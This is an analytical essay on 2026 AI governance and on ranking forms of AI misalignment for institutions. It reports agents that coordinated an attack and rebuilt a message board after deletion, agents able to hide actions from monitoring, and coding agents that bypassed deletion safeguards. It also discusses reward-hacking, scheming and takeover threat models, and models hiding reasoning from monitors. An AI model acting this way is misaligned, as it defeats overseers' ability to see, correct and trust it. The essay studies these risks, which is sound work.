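The accord reflects the US administration's choice to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, an approach the vice president praised at the accord's launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December, officials and six companies agreed that the companies would hire an outside auditor by 31 December and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company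 can replace the auditor it hires, though the reviews may still be thorough.

Congress moved more slowly. Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and will control hearings and subpoenas from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election, according to *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (National Law Review, 2026).

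### Why a developer that would rather wait may go on

Suppose two developers, A and B, each believe that a six-month pause would make their next models much safer. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for A and then for B. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B waits | B goes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes on** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both wait. But if A waits alone, it loses its customers and still has to live with B's unsafe model. If *p* is the probability A gives to B waiting, A's expected results are:

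value of waiting = 4*p*

value of going on = 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Waiting is better for developer A only if *p*, the chance that developer B also waits, is above two thirds. A may therefore continue even though it would prefer a joint pause and has no wish to beat B. Being confident enough to wait gets harder as the number of developers grows. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each of the other five had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, independently of the rest, the chance that all five would do so is only 59 per cent.

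Mutual verification helps in two ways. Inspectors could show A that B has stopped, which raises *p*. They could also warn A early if B restarts, so that A loses weeks instead of months. If this warning raised A's result for waiting alone from 0 to 1.5, A would need to be only one-third confident that B would wait too.

If continuing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better to continue, however much it trusted B to pause. But if inspectors would catch A immediately and B would then restart, A couldn't gain a lead by cheating. Its only options would be a joint pause worth 4 and a race worth 2.

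Three state lawmakers, from California, New York and Illinois, made a similar proposal on 4 September. Because AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act, they want AI companies to negotiate a shared pace of development and let third parties verify it (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

Inspectors would need access to a company's records to check that it was observing a pause. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and safety tests during its August pause, so seeing that a data centre was running would not have shown whether the work was permitted. Safety measures also cost money even without a pause. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covers. A competitor without such monitoring could run 20 per cent more agents on the same hardware.

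Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that competition always rewards carelessness. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo has outlasted less careful rivals. One rival, Cruise, lost its California permits in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later closed the robotaxi service. This is good evidence that regulators who can withdraw permits can make safety profitable when accidents happen in public. But the Medicare breach remained hidden for months, and OpenAI needed no permit to test its agent.

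States face the same choice, but no court can enforce a pause between them. Some may not want a pause. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), President Trump doesn't share experts' fears of losing control of AI and says its development can't be slowed. Verification can reassure a government that would like to wait, but it gives other governments no reason to stop.

### Quick reactions and limited investigations

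The response in 2026 was fast by the usual standards of public institutions. OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the July attack 44 days after it ended. The White House accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. These dates support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions can learn from early failures.

How much institutions learned depends on what outsiders could examine. OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR says its scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the planned repairs. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

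They also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They write that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Aircraft accident investigators with a legal right to the flight data don't face this pressure.

There are good reasons to take the investigators' work seriously. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to fill gaps in the data. The investigators stand by their conclusions and say the report notes any other removals by OpenAI that were important to those conclusions. The limits therefore weaken the report's evidence about how the agents behaved less than its evidence that OpenAI has fixed the causes.

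On 22 October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training its most capable models, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

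In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the July attack a major warning that might be the last. If later agents hide their actions better, rules that depend on a company noticing a breach will help less. In the Medicare case, a strict 48-hour reporting rule would have made OpenAI send its email about four weeks earlier, by 14 August, but would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

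## Which forms of misalignment matter most for collective decisions

A deadline for reporting misbehaviour only helps if somebody notices the misbehaviour, and some forms of misalignment are much easier to notice than others. They also differ in how common they are, how many agents they affect at once and how hard the damage is to repair. A council or ministry can't guard equally against all of them, and researchers disagree about which should come first.

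### Ten failures or a thousand

Suppose a country's public offices run 1,000 AI agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, for example by approving payments it should refuse. If the failures are independent, about ten agents fail in a typical year, and a year with more than 20 failures occurs less than once in 500 years. Because the rest keep working properly, the few failures will stand out to an auditor who compares offices.

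Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on one model and can fail only through a fault in its weights, which has a 1 per cent chance of taking effect each year. If it takes effect, every agent fails that year; otherwise none do. The expected number of failures is still ten a year. But in a year when the agents fail, an auditor comparing offices would see nothing unusual, because all the offices would look alike.

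| | Independent failures | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that more than half the agents fail | Practically zero | 1 per cent |
| Expected failures that a second agent misses | 0.1 | 10 |

The last row assumes that a second agent checks each agent's work and reports every failure unless it has failed too. If failures are independent, both agents fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so the checkers miss 0.1 failures on average among 1,000 agents. If failures share a cause, the checker always fails along with the agent it checks, so the checkers report none of the ten failures.

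The risk also builds up over time. If a developer updates the model every month, and each update has an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that affects every agent, the chance of at least one such fault within five years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent.

The offices could divide their agents equally among four unrelated models. At least one group of 250 would then fail in about 4 per cent of years, but the other 750 agents would usually still be working, and all four groups would fail together only once in 100 million years. The real gain is smaller because accurate models from rival companies tend to make the same mistakes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, whether a shared error stays local also depends on how the systems interact and which safeguards still work. Audits, for example, are a weaker safeguard when a ministry uses the same model to pay its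 bills and to audit them.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists other ways rare failures add up. A tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, a failing agent may copy itself or affect others, and competition may favour agents that drift away from their training. An institution can plan for the first as a bank plans for bad loans. The other two are more dangerous because they can turn a few separate failures into a general one.

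### Whether sound agents can expose the others

When AI agents fail independently of one another, this is reassuring only if people hear from the agents that still work properly. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical principles. In ten of the tasks, the AI had to write a consultant's proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits. These ten came from cases in which US agencies had taken action against real companies. In each group, agents with different roles emailed each other and produced one proposal.

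The groups' work scored higher than single agents' work on business value but lower on the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. This was partly because they refused the task more often, but they still scored 2.27 points higher when the researchers left refusals out. When some agents in a group refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on with those that cooperated. Simple forms of review didn't close the gap.

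Shen and colleagues chose tasks where profit conflicts with principle, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary office work. Models did most of the scoring, but people who rated 74 proposals blind also found a gap. The result still suggests that in the offices with 1,000 agents, even if 990 are aligned, their objections may never reach an official.

### The five forms compared

The table compares the forms of misalignment on five questions. Entries in italics rest mainly on argument, and the others have at least some direct evidence.

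| Form | How likely is it now? | Do many agents fail together? | Can people see it? | Does it damage correction? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Very: METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating | Often: copies learn the same shortcuts in training | Usually: the real result doesn't match the score | *Yes, if officials judge success by the figure that agents distort* | *Mostly: officials can change the measure, but agents may exploit the new one* |
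| Goal misgeneralisation | Fairly: researchers have shown it in simple games, and it may explain some agents' attacks | *Yes: new conditions can affect every copy at once* | *Late: nothing looks wrong until conditions change* | *Little: the records stay accurate* | *Usually, if people can do the work during retraining* |
| Scheming | Unknown: tests found no lasting hidden aim but couldn't rule one out | *Yes, if the aim is in the weights* | *Rarely: the agents behave well when watched* | *Severely: overseers rely on false evidence* | *Perhaps not, if the agents gain control first* |
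| Social misalignment | Very: firms and governments already gain at others' expense | *Partly: owners want different things, but competition pushes them the same way* | Often: the people harmed notice, though the owner may not care | *Slowly, as owners gain influence over regulators and courts* | *By law at first, but less easily once institutions stop needing people* |
| Goals from a group | Fairly: agents did this on a large scale in July 2026 | Yes: about 700 agents joined one attack | Partly: OpenAI had the messages but traced the attack a week late | Yes: no agent alerted a human | Partly: agents built a new message board after OpenAI erased the first |

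The question about correction deserves extra weight, because a society that can still correct mistakes can recover from the other kinds of damage. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the gravest failure may be that people lose the means to detect, contest and correct errors. Safety-critical fields stay safe despite mistakes because people can report and learn from them.

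How likely scheming is depends partly on how it is defined. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) counts any covert misalignment as scheming, and it describes coding agents that destroyed important files after bypassing safeguards against deletion. By that definition, scheming has already happened outside the laboratory, but it remains unproven under the narrower definition, which requires an agent to hide an aim in order to pursue it later.

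The evidence for goal misgeneralisation is clear but comes from simple systems, and no one has such a clean test for an agent that manages a housing budget. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a system trained to win a video game race in which a shiny coin always lay along the route. When the coin appeared elsewhere, the system kept veering towards it and sometimes lost.

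Reward hacking is unlikely to fade as models improve. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), it recurs whenever developers train capable models on imperfect measures, and the danger grows as the models gain autonomy. If an agent is central to a company's work, training it on one badly chosen reward could distort decisions throughout the company.

On present evidence, an institution deciding what to guard against this year should put reward hacking and group goals first. The July incident combined the two. Scheming has the worst entries in the table, but they rest on argument. Its rank depends on how much weight people give to a harm that no one has yet observed and that might be irreversible.

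### Hidden aims first

Researchers who expect an AI takeover give it the most weight among possible harms. 80,000 Hours counts power-seeking AI among the world's most pressing problems. It expects companies to build systems with long-term goals because these would be very valuable. It warns that a company might run hundreds of millions of copies of such a system without noticing its hidden goal.

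A hidden aim would make the shared failure among 1,000 agents worse, because the agents could wait to act until people depended on them, whereas a fault in the weights takes effect at a random time. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants all AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* connects this fear to visible misbehaviour. It argues that training a model on coding, hacking and games gives it goals based on success, such as finishing the current task, repeating the kinds of action that worked before and gaining abilities that help with most tasks. If so, reward hacking is an early sign of the goals that could later lead to a takeover, and it makes little sense to rank reward hacking and takeover separately.

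The weak point in the argument for putting scheming first is that tests have found no aim that agents carry from one task into unrelated work. Evidence that many copies share such an aim would be a strong reason to put scheming first.

### Obedient agents first

Researchers who study whole systems, such as Kulveit and colleagues, think that harm on this scale doesn't require a hidden aim. In Großmann's words, alignment "does not compose". Even if a developer shows that a model is safe, someone must still show that a group of agents running on it is safe, and that the group's dealings with people and institutions are too. He also argues that AI systems can change the values by which people judge them. For example, residents who have lived with automated payments for years may stop wanting an official to approve each one. A survey would then find no conflict between residents and agents, even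 though the agents helped create that agreement.

This ranking is too easy to defend if social misalignment includes every harm that obedient agents cause. Großmann warns against judging alignment by results. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later caused great harm, judging by results would mean calling that system misaligned in hindsight. Courts avoid this problem in negligence cases by asking what someone could have known at the time. By that test, the city that sent homeless families to a neighbouring town's hotels is responsible for the crowded schools there, because anyone could have foreseen the crowding. A firm that automates its invoices is probably not responsible for a general loss of human influence 20 years later.

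Even with the narrower definition, the ranking holds only if competition pushes owners to hand over decisions they would rather keep, and if institutions serve people less once those institutions need them less.

### Everyday failures first

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on ordinary accidents and careless deployment because, in *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict slow adoption and lasting human control. They revised part of this view after the break-ins. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. But they say that known methods of control, meaning limits and monitoring outside the model, would have prevented the Hugging Face attack,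 so they expect extra money to do more good in control than in alignment.

Others rank the risks similarly for different reasons. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), blames training that relentlessly optimizes crude measures such as user approval and test scores. He wants companies to build AI for narrow uses with carefully chosen measures. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who say they have no special expertise in AI doubt that agents act on motives of their own and worry more about governments and criminals who use them as tools.

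*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Which forms of misalignment matter most depends largely on three of them: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control is enough without alignment, and that society can give low priority to "speculative" risks. If AI spreads quickly or agents learn to defeat outside controls, small failures may no longer come early enough to serve as warnings.

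A survey of experts doesn't settle which forms of misalignment matter most. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments took no new precautions, the average estimates were 18 per cent for concentrated power and about 17 per cent each for misalignment and competition between developers. With cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 11, 9 and 7 per cent respectively.

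Those differences are too small to rank the categories, and the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities", which had the highest estimate at 21.5 per cent, includes harm from misaligned systems. The experts also answered before the 2026 break-ins. Overreliance on AI, an everyday failure, ranked 20th for severity but eighth among the risks that experts worried about most.

### An honest agent with a harmful owner

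Suppose a landlord owns a third of a city's flats and wants rents to stay high. The landlord's AI agent files a legally valid objection to every plan for new housing, and answers truthfully when officials ask what it is doing and for whom. If the planning office can decide 100 objections a month and the agent files 3,000, the office needs two and a half years to clear them. Großmann notes that many institutions rely on action on this scale being expensive, and AI agents make it cheap.

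The agent is directly aligned, like the one in Korinek and Balwit's example of Mark and his social network. A city that spent its whole safety budget looking for hidden aims would find none, even though its process for deciding where to build had stopped working. This case is a reason not to make scheming the top concern in every institution.

Someone who fears a takeover could reply that the city can recover, because the council can trace the landlord and can charge a fee for each objection or group similar ones together. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence because they accept that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users. The reply fails only if the landlord has enough influence to stop the council from changing its rules, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on that premise.

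AI developers could also train agents to refuse to file mass objections. But the same rule would stop a tenants' association from using its own agent to file 3,000 valid objections to evictions. The AI developer would then be deciding which side of a local dispute could use its agents.

### An agent that everyone can see is misaligned

Now suppose the city's housing agent keeps renting overpriced private flats, and the council, the newspapers and the tenants all know it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect misbehavior to usually be this visible. They think agents will misbehave while they are still too weak to cause serious harm and too clumsy to hide it, so society will have time to react. They cite the fierce public response to the 2026 incidents, but say it is not yet clear whether companies will change.

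Correction can be quick when nobody depends on the faulty version. 80,000 Hours cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that praised users and their ideas uncritically. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and restored the earlier version within days.

The city can't do that if it has dismissed its 60 caseworkers. If the agent wastes $2 million a year, but rehiring the caseworkers would cost $4 million a year more than running the agent, the council saves money by keeping an agent it knows is misaligned.

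People also have to look for signs of misalignment. The July agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but nobody at OpenAI read this in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that AI companies now automate so much of their oversight that they find it harder to tell whether and how it works. Visible failures may also become rarer because models learn to hide them. Großmann cites research by Baker and colleagues, who found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage this.

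The council could protect itself by keeping ten of the 60 caseworkers. At $70,000 each, they would cost $700,000 a year, less than a fifth of what the agent saves. The caseworkers could compare the agent's decisions with their own, and if the council had to switch the agent off, they could take over the most urgent cases and train new staff.
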